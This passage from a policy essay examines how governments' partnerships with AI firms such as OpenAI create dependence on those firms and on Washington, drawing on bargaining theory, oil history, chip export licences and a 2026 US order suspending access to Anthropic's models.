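The protection is also weaker where governments run the service themselves. The limits on localisation and the promise of transparency apply to products that OpenAI provides directly to consumers. OpenAI encouraged administrators of organisational accounts to follow the same principles but didn't require it. Estonia's pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, which schools and universities administer, so those two commitments may not cover it, although the red lines do.

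The localisation policy offers little to a government that wants control. OpenAI writes the rules and can rewrite them, and nothing in the policy gives partner governments a vote on changes. OpenAI revised the rules on 29 October 2026, when *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the Model Spec around five values. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

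A partnership also does not guarantee access to the newest model. In its security principles for the programme, OpenAI reserves the right to approve everyone who gains access to its models and to assess the risks of each new deployment. It warns that some advanced models may be too risky for certain places. These precautions are sensible, but a country that signs to avoid later or worse access may still end up with it.

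### Democratic AI and undemocratic partners

OpenAI also presents the choice of supplier as a choice between political systems. In its launch post, it defined "democratic AI" as AI that protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles. Under these principles, people should be free to choose how they work with and direct AI, governments should not use it to amass control, and companies should compete in a free market. OpenAI contrasted this with authoritarian AI, by which it mainly meant China's.

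The argument has some merit. A government that rejects American models will probably use someone else's, and those come with their own rules. In its principles for national security work, OpenAI also says that if the United States and its allies lacked advanced AI while authoritarian states had it, the balance of power could shift against democracy and human rights. That is a reason for democracies to have advanced AI, but it doesn't show that any of them should get it from one particular company.

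OpenAI has a commercial motive for making these claims. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) pointed out that global expansion will help determine whether the company's enormous investments pay off. Tech Policy Press reported that Marietje Schaake, a Stanford scholar and former member of the European Parliament, rejects the premise altogether. She argues that American technology companies, by supporting the Trump administration, are helping to unravel an international order based on democracy and the rule of law. If she is right, buying a system from an American company doesn't ensure that it is democratic.

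Stargate's first major foreign partner, the UAE, made the pitch harder to believe. The country's "not free" rating fits badly with a definition that includes preventing governments from using AI to amass control. Meinhardt and colleagues note OpenAI's reply that "partnering with non-democratic governments can help them become more liberal". This prediction would take years to test. The most obvious way a partnership could have this effect is by giving residents a source of information that the state does not edit, but the exception for local law weakens that argument.

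A more concrete reply is that OpenAI's restrictions apply in Abu Dhabi as they do elsewhere. In a June document on Amnesty International's website, OpenAI (2026) said that it designs its commercial standards to prevent its models from facilitating mass domestic surveillance and persecution. But to enforce those standards against the UAE, OpenAI would have to act against a government that hosts its computing and whose investment company owns part of it. The partnership could therefore co-opt OpenAI too, leading it to enforce its standards less strictly against the UAE.

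The objection does much more to weaken the claim that the programme spreads democracy than the claim that partners gain from it, and it does not show that the UAE made a bad deal.

### Managed interdependence

Meinhardt and colleagues, who aren't selling a deal, make a version of the argument that doesn't depend on the overhang figures or the democratic label. They warn about dependence but don't advise governments to refuse American offerings. They define sovereignty as a state's capacity to act deliberately and make its own decisions about AI while relying on others, and they call the task "calibrating interdependence". All the local champions in their survey of smaller suppliers have notable foreign dependencies. Sovereign Australia AI, for example, a start-up that wants to build a model on Australian data, relies on Nvidia's chips. Buying from a domestic firm changes which foreign companies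 a country relies on, and may improve the terms, but it doesn't end the reliance.

Experts at a June 2026 workshop of the Carnegie Endowment and Stanford reached a similar view. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, the resulting memo from the Stanford Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, suggests that "AI agency" is a better term than "sovereignty" for what countries want, which is the ability to make and carry out choices in their own interest. They will probably seek assured access to foreign models and build some domestic capacity in case they lose it. To deter a cut-off, they can use whatever the AI industry needs from them, such as critical minerals, cheap energy, a large market or valuable data. The memo warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once, because suppliers will then diversify away from that country.

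Agency in this sense does not necessarily make a country a check on AI firms. According to the memo, sovereignty debates in many middle powers and emerging economies rarely concern catastrophic risks from AI, which seem remote compared with economic needs and secure access. A country could gain a good deal of agency from a partnership and use all of it to get lower prices and more local jobs. Its citizens might be better off, but the firm would be under no more pressure to test a dangerous model carefully.

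Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, tried to work out mathematically how open a country should be to foreign AI. Both work at the consulting firm Accenture, though they wrote in a personal capacity. They let openness, *O*, run from 0 (complete self-reliance) to 1 (fully networked with the rest of the world), and have a government maximise

welfare = α*S* + (1 − α) × *g* ln(1 + *kO*) − λ*pO*.

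Here *S* is an index of national capacity in data, computing, models and local norms, and α is the weight the government puts on it. The middle term is the benefit of openness, which grows more slowly as openness increases; *g* and *k* set its size and shape. The last term is the cost of exposure, where *p* is the cost of each unit of openness and λ is the government's sensitivity to risk. The government should open up until the last bit of openness brings as much benefit as cost, which gives

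best *O* = (1 − α)*g* / (λ*p*) − 1/*k*,

or 0 or 1 if the formula gives a number outside that range.

Suppose that α is 0.5, *g* is 1 and *k* is 4 (invented values). The best level of openness is then 0.75 if the exposure cost λ*p* is 0.5, and 0.25 if the cost is 1. Singh and Sengupta conclude that the extremes are rarely best and that most countries should choose managed interdependence. The formula alone doesn't establish this, because with these values complete self-reliance is optimal at a cost of 2 or more and full openness is optimal at 0.4 or less, and the paper doesn't estimate the cost for any country.

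The model also leaves out time. The worry about co-optation is that the cost of exposure rises as ministries build their work around a supplier. A government might sensibly choose 0.75 when the cost is 0.5, then find five years later that the cost has doubled and it would prefer 0.25. Whether it can move to 0.25 depends on how easily it can leave the supplier, which depends on what it negotiated at the start.

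### Terms that might keep dependence within bounds

For India, Singh and Sengupta recommend running AI for sensitive public services inside the country, writing migration and exit terms into contracts, and keeping domestic fallbacks for critical work. They say a government should approve each further step towards openness only if the benefit at least matches the added exposure. They give no example of a government that has used a partnership's exit terms, so they have not yet shown that their advice works in practice.

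An exit clause reduces what a government would lose if the service ended. It might oblige the supplier to return all data in a usable format, keep the service running for a year while the government switches to a replacement, and place the connecting software in escrow with a third party that would release it if the supplier withdrew. In the earlier invented example, the government stopped enforcing once losing the service would cost it $800 million. If exit terms cut that loss to $500 million, the total cost of enforcing falls from $120 million to $90 million. That is less than the $100 million gain, so the government enforces again.

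However, an exit clause can't restore staff who have left or procedures that officials have forgotten. Getting data back is also worth little to a country that contributed language data as its part of the deal, as Iceland did, because a company can't easily remove what a trained model has learned from that data. And the clause has no effect on shares, a telecom operator's debts or a minister's reputation.

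Using several suppliers also reduces a government's fear of losing a service, provided that the government already uses the second one for real work. A ministry that runs both ChatGPT and Claude can drop either firm for breaking a rule. It would be in a much weaker position over a safety rule that both firms opposed, because it could lose both at once. Using several suppliers may also give more local companies an interest in leniency, as each supplier brings its own partners.

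Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, give a government more protection if a supplier withdraws, because the supplier can't take back a copy the government already holds. OpenAI released such models in August 2025 and, according to its *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), made them part of OpenAI for Countries. A telecom operator could also run them in its data halls if the main supplier left, as long as its contracts allowed that.

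The value of this fallback depends on the task. The workshop memo distinguishes uses for which "good enough" AI will do from those that need frontier models, and notes that many countries haven't decided which of their uses belong in each group. A tax office may manage well with an older open model, while a cyber-defence agency may not. Meinhardt and colleagues add that running open models at scale usually still requires proprietary chips and cloud services, so a government that can do without OpenAI may still depend on Nvidia or Microsoft.

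A minister gets less credit for a "sovereign" system if the agreement is published and voters can read that the supplier decides which models the country receives. Other governments can also see the terms and demand the same, which makes it harder for a firm to win over one country with a private favour. But publication leaves ministries just as reliant on the service, and it can make it harder for a minister to abandon a deal whose promises are now public.

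Joint purchasing makes a supplier less likely to withdraw access. If ten countries buy under one contract, a firm that cuts off one of them risks losing the other nine, and no country can easily leave the group for a better offer. The workshop memo describes pooled purchasing as necessary for any real alternative to the American and Chinese suppliers. It also predicts difficulties, because the countries would first have to agree on common standards and Washington might offer some of them separate deals to break up the group. A buying group that chose a single supplier would also make all its members dependent on the same firm.

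The terms of a service contract don't affect a state's shareholding. A government can avoid the financial interest that comes with shares by not buying them, or keep it from influencing enforcement decisions by separating the regulator from the ministry that signs the partnership and the fund that invests. Separation addresses all four routes because it changes who makes enforcement decisions rather than what the country could lose. For this to work, the regulator needs its own budget and technical staff, a head whom ministers can't easily dismiss, and no duty to promote the AI industry. Even then, it can enforce only existing rules, and the ministers who signed the partnership will help write any new law that frontier AI requires.

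## The argument that host governments end up with the stronger hand

A firm that only sells software can leave a country within weeks. If it has also built a data centre there, it has to leave behind the building, the substation and the grid connection. Some analysts therefore expect the deals to strengthen governments, because AI firms will have billions of dollars invested in places where host governments control the electricity and the permits. A firm that would lose a lot by leaving is less likely to leave, so the government has less to fear from enforcing the law.

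### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon, who ran Harvard University's research project on multinational companies, set out the theory behind this argument in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). He called it the obsolescing bargain and applied it to natural resources, as Eden recounts in *The realist adjusts the sails* (2000). Before it invests, a mining company can choose between several countries, and it has skills and machinery that the host lacks. The host competes for the mine by offering low taxes and a long concession. Once the mine is built, the company can't move it to another country, and everyone can see how much it earns. Local engineers meanwhile learn the work, so the host needs the company less each year. The government starts to ask first for higher taxes and eventually, perhaps, for ownership of the whole mine.

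Suppose a mine costs $1 billion to build and earns $150 million a year after running costs (invented figures). The company will build only if it can keep $100 million a year, so the government can ask for at most $50 million. Once the mine exists, the company can't get its billion back by leaving. It would rather keep $10 million a year than nothing, so the government can raise its demand to $140 million. Companies can foresee this, so they want long contracts and guarantees before they start.

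The wave of nationalisations in the early 1970s seemed to prove Vernon right. But governments have expropriated foreign investors more often in mining and petroleum than in other industries, even allowing for the size of those sectors, according to Hajzler's *Resource Based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies* (2011). Kobrin's *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (1987) examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries and found no inherent decline in the companies' bargaining position. Power could shift to the host where the technology was mature and the local plant was not closely tied into a global network. Where the technology kept changing, the shift was very slow, and the company might even grow stronger. Kobrin measured bargaining success by the share of the subsidiary that the parent company still owned,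 which leaves out taxes and regulation.

*From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) reviews the case studies, several of which are evidence against the thesis. Mexico had the most power over foreign carmakers when they were first seeking access to its market. The carmakers gained power once local suppliers and dealers depended on them. In India between 1973 and 1985, foreign companies with more advanced technology were better able to keep their terms. So were those with larger investments, although having more to lose should have weakened their position. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott, which had built up allies in Chile and abroad, recovered nearly the full value of its investment, while Anaconda, which had no domestic allies, got nothing.

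According to the same review, most scholars of international business thought by 2004 that the thesis was no longer useful. Eden and colleagues wanted to keep a looser version, in which companies and governments bargain repeatedly over particular policies and power can shift in either direction. Vernon later observed, in *Research on transnational corporations*, that most of the foreign subsidiaries founded after the Second World War earned their profits from patents, technology and management systems. This suggests a limit to his original thesis, because a government can't obtain those by seizing a factory.

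A data centre is a fixed structure like a mine, but most of its value comes from technology that changes every year.

### What happened with oil

The thesis held up best in the oil industry, and Yew and colleagues use that industry's history to examine sovereign AI. In the early twentieth century, American and British companies obtained concessions in the Middle East, contracts that gave them exclusive rights to the oil under large areas of land. Aramco, then an American company, described its business in Saudi Arabia as the "Arabian-American Partnership". It hired historians and political scientists to write about its part in modernising the country. The monarchy also gained, because Aramco's historians produced evidence for its territorial claims. Yew and colleagues see the same language of partnership and national progress in Nvidia's marketing of sovereign AI.

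In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, now BP, relied on formulas. Its original 1901 concession promised the Iranian government 16% of net profits, so the payment depended on the company's own accounts. Iranians repeatedly disputed the royalties, and the company answered with new calculations. Yew and colleagues argue that this turned the political question of who should control the oil into a technical one that the company's accountants were better placed to answer.

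Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951. British staff left, the large oil companies boycotted Iranian oil, and exports almost stopped. Two years later, a coup backed by Britain and the United States removed the prime minister who had carried out the nationalisation. Saudi Arabia waited longer and bought out Aramco's American owners in stages, finishing in 1980. Both countries had the oil on their own territory, but Iran nationalised before it was able to sell its oil without the companies.

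New kinds of contract replaced the concessions in the 1970s and gave producing countries more formal control. Yew and colleagues argue that this control often meant little because the governments could not properly scrutinise the companies. They quote an earlier work on the contracts, which warned that such countries might be unable to exercise "more than token authority over the oil companies". Even nationalisation left producers dependent on foreign experts. Local workers had mostly learned to operate particular suppliers' machines, while research and engineering stayed abroad. Nvidia's programmes carry a similar risk. The company has trained more than 100,000 developers in India, and firms need a licence, priced by the number of chips they run, to use its NeMo software in a finished product.

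"Token authority" is too strong a verdict on the whole period. By 1973 the producing countries were coordinating their output, and Western governments felt their own sovereignty was under threat, as Yew and colleagues themselves mention. A government that couldn't audit a refinery could still stop the flow of oil. Similarly, a host government needs experts and access to find out whether an AI firm has tested a dangerous model properly, but it can cut off the power without either.

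Yew and colleagues accept that the comparison with oil has limits. The most serious is that oil companies came because the oil was there, while AI firms present themselves as bringing the resource with them. Yew and colleagues reply that this can hide what the firms take out, including data and the use of land and energy. That is a fair point about who benefits, but it does little for the host's bargaining power. BP could not have moved an Iranian oil field to Norway, whereas an AI firm that loses a data centre site can look for electricity in another country and take its models with it.

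### Who has sunk the money

The law firm Quinn Emanuel makes almost the same argument as Vernon about AI in *AI Data Center Buildout* (2026), although it doesn't mention him. Governments now compete for data centres with tax breaks and quick permits. Once built, a data centre depends for decades on electricity, water and licences that the same governments control, and the firm concludes that the host then has more practical leverage than it did before construction. The note advertises legal advice on investment treaties, so the firm has a reason to exaggerate the danger. The mechanism is still plausible, especially where a foreign company pays. Microsoft is investing $15.2 billion in AI infrastructure in the UAE, and Google has committed $15 billion to a site in Visakhapatnam in India. If either government raised the price of power after the buildings were up, the American company would have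 to pay more or write off part of its investment.

Stargate UAE works differently, because the Emirati company G42 builds the campus and American firms operate it. According to *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the recent agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia pair Gulf funding with American technology. Leicht notes in *Datacenter Delusions* that under the Emirati deal, G42 would also buy and run a large number of Nvidia's best chips itself.

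This may reverse Vernon's bargain. Before construction, the Emirati side can still spend its money on something else. Afterwards, it owns an expensive building full of chips and needs a tenant. If OpenAI then asked for lower rent or an exemption from a new regulation, G42 would be the party that had already sunk its capital. The equivalent in the invented mine would be the government paying the billion dollars and the mining company bringing only the drills.

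But the reversal is incomplete. G42 could rent the machines to another developer if one wanted them at that price and the supplier's terms allowed it. A long lease with penalties for leaving early would tie OpenAI down as well. Leicht asks whether the UAE or any other country can become an "AI oil state", and concludes that many of the countries now buying computing power are not on track to turn it into leverage. He is increasingly unsure what most of them, apart from the UAE, want to do with it.

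### Chips lose value quickly

Chips almost always lose value while a government negotiates, whereas an oil field can gain value. A hypothetical campus cost $10 billion, including $7 billion for chips and $3 billion for land, buildings and power equipment. The owner writes off the chips evenly over five years, or $1.4 billion a year. For simplicity, this example assumes the rest keeps its value.

| Years after opening | Chips | Land, buildings and power | Total |
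|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $7.0bn | $3.0bn | $10.0bn |
| 1 | $5.6bn | $3.0bn | $8.6bn |
| 3 | $2.8bn | $3.0bn | $5.8bn |
| 5 | $0 | $3.0bn | $3.0bn |

If a foreign firm paid for everything, it has $10 billion at risk on the first day but only $5.8 billion after three years. It may be able to reduce that further by taking the chips with it. Some of them are small enough to smuggle, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). A firm that got all its chips out after three years would abandon only the $3 billion site, although the host's customs officers might stop the chips from leaving. After five years the chips have no book value, but they may still run, and customers will pay to use them when computing power is scarce. A new generation of chips can also make them uneconomic before the five years are up.

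The host's hold over the plant therefore fades unless the owner keeps updating the equipment. To restore the chips' value to $7 billion after three years, the foreign firm would have to spend another $4.2 billion, which would also give the host power over that new investment. The firm will spend the money only if it expects decent treatment. If the government has just doubled the electricity price, the firm can let the site age and put its new chips elsewhere. Eden and colleagues describe the same pattern in manufacturing, where a steady supply of new technology gives the host a reason to keep the company's goodwill, so the bargain need not obsolesce.

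When the host has paid for the campus, the host bears the loss in value. After three years, G42 or a similar company would have lost $4.2 billion on its chips and would need to buy replacements to keep its tenant.

### What a government could do with a seized data centre

Expropriation is the extreme case, and milder threats get some of their force from it. Silicon Continent's *Should everyone get an AI industry* describes the fear that an unreliable host might hold the data centre hostage for a larger share of the profits, or take control of the advanced AI itself.

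A government that seized a data center would have a building, a power supply and several thousand racks of working machines, but it might not have a frontier model. Although the weights have to be on the machines for the model to run, the developer can encrypt them and, with a little warning, delete them. The government could still use an open-weight model, but it would have lost the service that made the partnership attractive.

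The host government might get hold of the model's weights anyway. Yusuf Mahmood, a research fellow at RAND, told the publication Transformer that adequately securing them would be significantly harder in data centres abroad. A copy of a frontier model would probably be worth more than the building. But the copy would receive no improvements or security fixes, and newer models would overtake it within months.

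The machines would also begin to fail. Chips, cables and cooling pumps need replacing, and the software that coordinates thousands of processors needs maintenance from the people who wrote it. A supplier would not send spare parts for machines seized from its customer, even if Washington still licensed the exports. Engineers can keep a cluster running for a while with parts from broken machines, but the cluster will gradually shrink.

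A government that seizes a campus may also have to compensate its owner. According to Quinn Emanuel, at least 2,608 international investment agreements are in force, and many let a foreign investor take a government to arbitration. The tribunal usually awards money rather than ordering the government to reverse its decision. If a government seized the hypothetical campus after three years and had to pay its full book value, it would pay $5.8 billion for used equipment, and the only people who could maintain that equipment would have opposed the seizure.

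Treaties also affect ordinary regulation. Peru withdrew its approval of the Santa Ana silver project after sustained local protests, and a tribunal found that this indirectly expropriated the Canadian owner, Bear Creek Mining. A government that revoked a data centre's permit after similar protests might face a similar claim. A rule that applies to every company and follows proper procedure is much safer, and many treaties exempt genuine security measures. Still, owning a data centre in the country can give a foreign firm a legal claim against the government that it would not have had if it had only sold subscriptions.

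The threat of seizure still gives the government some leverage, because the firm could lose billions even if the government gained nothing. But the threat is not very credible, since a government that carried it out would lose its AI service, have to pay compensation and frighten off other investors. The government is more likely to hold up a permit or ask for a higher tax. The firm could survive either, so the government would probably win only a modest concession.

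### When the host gains leverage

Host governments have the most power over a firm that cannot quickly replace its site. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that starting a data centre a year late costs more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its total value. A company should be willing to pay at least double American power prices to avoid that delay. A firm that had to abandon a working site and build another could lose more than a year. Before the war with Iran, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*.

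Those two figures also show how narrow a host's advantage can be, since the UAE was quicker by only about two months. In the Carnegie Endowment's ranking of host countries, a one-year delay would push the United States from the top group to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If India became a year faster, it would rise from fifth to second. With so many countries close together, a host that demands too much from one firm may lose the next one to a country such as Finland. Speed also helps the host mainly before construction, which is the opposite of what Vernon described. Once the site is running, the host has already delivered its main attraction and can bargain with speed again only if the firm wants to expand.

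The host's leverage also depends on what the site is used for. Data centres that answer users' questions work better near those users, so a firm that wants to serve a large market has a reason to stay. Training is much less tied to a location, and Clifford Chance's *Data Centres and AI Compute Infrastructure Insights 2026* (2026) warns that it may move to more flexible jurisdictions if regulation becomes too heavy. A firm can choose another location before it builds, but it can't easily move in the middle of a training run. A government that hosted a large part of a developer's training capacity could stop a run by cutting the power, something no other foreign government could do.

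Brookings, in a project that Google's charitable arm supports, treats this as a danger to the United States, warning that host states "may acquire structural leverage" over American technology if much of the industry moves abroad, and that relocation would make this costly to undo. People who want more checks on AI firms might welcome that leverage if hosts used it to demand safety tests and not just cheaper access or help with surveillance. The leverage is still mostly hypothetical, and Brookings thinks AI data centres are unlikely to become as concentrated abroad as advanced chipmaking is in Taiwan. Firms have had another reason to spread out their sites since March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged three of Amazon's data-centre facilities in the Middle East.

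A government can improve its position by approving a campus in stages, so that the firm always needs the next permit. It can also train people to run the site without the firm. Saudi Arabia now scores Aramco's suppliers on local training, research and wages, and Yew and colleagues suggest a similar measure for AI. It would separate skills tied to one company's tools from skills that work with any supplier. Training people in transferable skills makes the firm easier to replace. A right to inspect the firm's operations would help more with safety, since a government that can't see how a model is trained doesn't know when to use its power over the electricity.

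According to Eden and colleagues, companies can keep a bargain from obsolescing by allying with local firms, spreading production over several countries, and giving the government a share in the venture. Sovereign AI partnerships often include all of these, whether or not the companies intend them as protection. A host has the stronger hand when the foreign firm has paid for a site it can't soon replace and still wants to expand there. It loses much of that advantage if its own wealth fund and its largest telecom operator have also invested in the site.

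## The argument that the dependence is on Washington, not on the firm

A host government that negotiates with OpenAI over a data centre is also dealing with the United States. The best AI chips are American designs, and the US government decides which foreign buyers can get them. In June 2026 it ordered an American company to cut off every foreign user of two finished models. Some observers therefore see the partnerships as American statecraft that companies carry out. If they are right, a country that signs with OpenAI ties itself more to the United States than to OpenAI, and its regulators have more to fear from Washington's reaction than from the company's.

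### Weaponized interdependence

Hirschman studied pairs of countries, while the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) study networks in which many countries exchange money, data or goods through a few central hubs. They argue that hubs usually form for commercial reasons. For example, a bank joins the messaging system that other banks already use, which makes the system more useful to the next bank. A rival system would then have to persuade many banks to switch at once. Hubs can form without anyone thinking about political power, but the company that runs a hub has to obey the government of the place where it operates.

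Farrell and Newman call a government's use of such a hub against others weaponized interdependence, and describe two forms. In the panopticon effect, the government collects information that passes through the hub. In the chokepoint effect, it stops an opponent from using the hub. The United States and its allies could do both with SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012, after the EU imposed sanctions.

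To cut a country off from a hub, a government needs both jurisdiction over the hub and the laws and agencies to give the order. In 2019, Farrell and Newman thought that the United States could watch other countries through American internet companies but lacked the domestic institutions to make those companies cut a country off.

Farrell and Newman's theory fits AI chips better than AI models. It excludes goods that have many suppliers and need no shared network, and an AI model is close to that description if a ministry can replace ChatGPT with a downloaded alternative. The ministry will probably still run the replacement on Nvidia's chips. Other countries also have such power. Farrell and Newman's *The Weaponized World Economy*, in Foreign Affairs, describes a world in which powers other than the United States can use chokepoints of their own.

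### Licences for chips

American companies need a licence from the US Commerce Department to send advanced chips to many countries. Washington extended this requirement to the UAE in 2023. That December, G42's chief executive told the Financial Times that his company was dropping its Chinese hardware suppliers because it could not work with both sides. No AI firm had the power, or much reason, to demand that.

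The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have sorted countries into tiers and limited chip imports for those in the middle tier, including the UAE. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping some version of the tiers while using chips as leverage to make deals with "geopolitical swing states". In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the rule, which nobody had enforced, and began making deals country by country.

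That same month, the UAE reached an agreement that included the campus in Abu Dhabi, but the chips came slowly. Bloomberg reported in October that the first licences left out G42, and that Washington issued them only after the UAE made concrete plans to invest in the United States in return. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

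Qatar followed a year later. Washington agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate, and up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company. The deal sets rules on physical and remote access and on checking who the customers are, and American officials will monitor compliance. Washington can therefore learn a good deal about how Qatar uses the chips and hold back later shipments if it objects. In the previous section's terms, the United States is the party that approves the project in stages, so the host always needs its next permit from Washington.

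Washington also uses licences to steer countries towards American operators. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. A Singaporean cloud company may therefore have to wait for chips that Microsoft can bring into Singapore without a licence. Singapore was listed even though it had signed an agreement with Anthropic a month earlier. The bureau also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, a threat no company could make.

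### OpenAI's security paper and Pax Silica

OpenAI was open about its closeness to the US government. The security paper that accompanied OpenAI for Countries in May 2025 listed three principles: extending OpenAI's technology leadership, building an international coalition to promote American-built democratic AI, and keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. OpenAI wrote that it was working with the officials who oversee export controls to make sure its partnerships met their standards. It gave the same reason for including partner investment in Stargate's American sites.

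The paper is good evidence that OpenAI wanted Washington to see the programme as serving American policy, but weaker evidence that Washington directs it. A company that needs export licences has a strong reason to describe its business plan as a national mission.

Pax Silica is an alliance of governments, led by the US State Department, that aims to secure the supply chain for chips and advanced manufacturing and to counter Chinese AI. Its members include Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel, and India joined in February 2026, according to Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026). Germany and the EU signed on in June. In August the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

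Membership gives a government reasons to stay on good terms with Washington even if it has no contract with an AI firm. But several members make things that American companies can't easily do without, such as South Korea's memory chips, so the dependence is mutual.

### The American SI Exports Program

In July 2025, the White House announced a programme to promote American AI abroad. Originally called the American AI Exports Program, it became the American SI Exports Program after the administration adopted "Super Intelligence" as its term for AI. Groups of companies assemble packages covering everything from chips to applications, which US officials offer to foreign governments.

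The conditions favour American suppliers. In principle, at least 51% of the hardware's value must be American-made, the model developer must be majority American-owned, and Chinese open-weight models are banned, according to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi. The Commerce Department can exempt another country's "national champion", but only in its home market. Mistral, for example, could supply the models for a package in France if American firms supplied the hardware.

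The department received 78 applications and named the first 33 packages on 16 November 2026. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes a package led by the business-software company Salesforce, which runs on Salesforce's cloud and uses models from Salesforce and other companies. OpenAI is one of the programme's anchor partners. *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen* (EconoTimes, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, listed Nvidia as a likely choice and Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic as possible ones.

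The chosen groups get priority when US officials meet foreign governments, faster export-control reviews, and priority referrals for federal financing. None of this guarantees a licence or a loan, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, considers the programme's own funding modest. Faster reviews should matter most to companies that ship chips and much less to those selling chatbot subscriptions, which don't normally need a licence.

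Chile's MoU with OpenAI shows how little a deal under the programme may involve. Chile's science minister signed it in California on 17 November, the day after the Commerce Department named the packages. OpenAI and the ministry will explore using AI for the ministry's paperwork and training civil servants, and start-ups could get technical advice and mentoring. Constantin reported that the export programme backs the agreement, but none of these activities seems to need an export licence or a federal loan. Washington appears to have contributed only its endorsement, and Chile would probably lose little if that were withdrawn.

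Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) had warned about such deals in June in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, arguing that the administration should treat the programme as economic statecraft and not as a way to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. *An AI Exports Program Without a Map* describes two forces that could misdirect the programme: "commercial gravity", which draws companies to easy markets, and "political gravity", which favours the deals that officials and well-connected firms want. The call for proposals did little to counter either, since it named no priority countries and left selection largely to the department's discretion. In late November the programme also opened to applications for single deals without a full package, which may make it even easier to submit a sale that was already under way.

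If these critics are right, firms use the state as much as the state uses them. A company gets diplomatic help and an official endorsement for a sale it had already planned, and the administration can claim the sale as a political success. GPPi also offers a more suspicious reading, in which Washington might refuse restricted chips to countries that don't buy American technology at every level, or offer concessions on other issues to countries that do. GPPi thinks the truth is probably a mix of the two. The Gulf chip deals look more like the suspicious reading, while Chile's MoU looks like a commercial sale with official endorsement.

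### When Anthropic and the US government disagreed

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic objected publicly in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which said the government seemed worried about a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration that turned up only a few minor software flaws, all already known, which other public models could also find. It thought the order was a misunderstanding but obeyed it.

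The US government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and Anthropic announced four days later that the government had lifted the controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters report, quotes the letter that withdrew them. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on releases of future models, and to report malicious activity. Washington therefore gained more influence over the company and a new source of information about how people use its models.

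This is the best evidence that partner governments depend on Washington. Anthropic did not want to cut anyone off, and the foreign governments affected had no quarrel with the company. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, yet British hospitals, companies and researchers lost access to the model along with everyone else. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export controls in this way. Washington had found a legal way to use a model developer as a chokepoint, a kind of power that Farrell and Newman thought it lacked over internet companies.

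Many foreign politicians drew the same conclusion. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) quotes Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney: "It is never a good idea to have one option." The French AI and Digital Council wrote that the long-feared "kill switch" had become real. It also pointed to 2019, when Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after an executive order from President Trump.

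But the order may not have been aimed at foreign governments. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that it does not look like a deliberate move against Europe. Export control was probably the only legal tool immediately available, and Americans lost the models too. Fortune (2026) suggests that the target may have been Anthropic, which Trump had called an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company". If so, the episode shows that Washington can cut off its allies, but it gives little evidence of whether Washington would do so to win an argument with them.

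Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to reduce their dependence later.

### Telling the two kinds of dependence apart

Either the firm or the US government can stop a service, so the risk of being cut off doesn't show which of them a country depends on. One test is whether switching to another American supplier would solve the problem. When OpenAI paused its British data-centre project, Britain was free to approach Google or Microsoft. A second American supplier was less useful in June 2026, because OpenAI also delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and limited the model to a small group of vetted partners. A ministry that used both Claude and ChatGPT would have kept both companies' older models but might not have had the newest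 model from either.

Who controls the terms depends on the type of deal. OpenAI decides how ChatGPT behaves for users in Malta and what Estonia may change in its version for schools. Washington decides how many chips a Gulf data centre receives, which companies run them and what checks those companies' customers must pass. Countries that host data centres but are not among America's closest allies are therefore the most exposed to Washington, while a schools contract mainly makes a country dependent on the firm.

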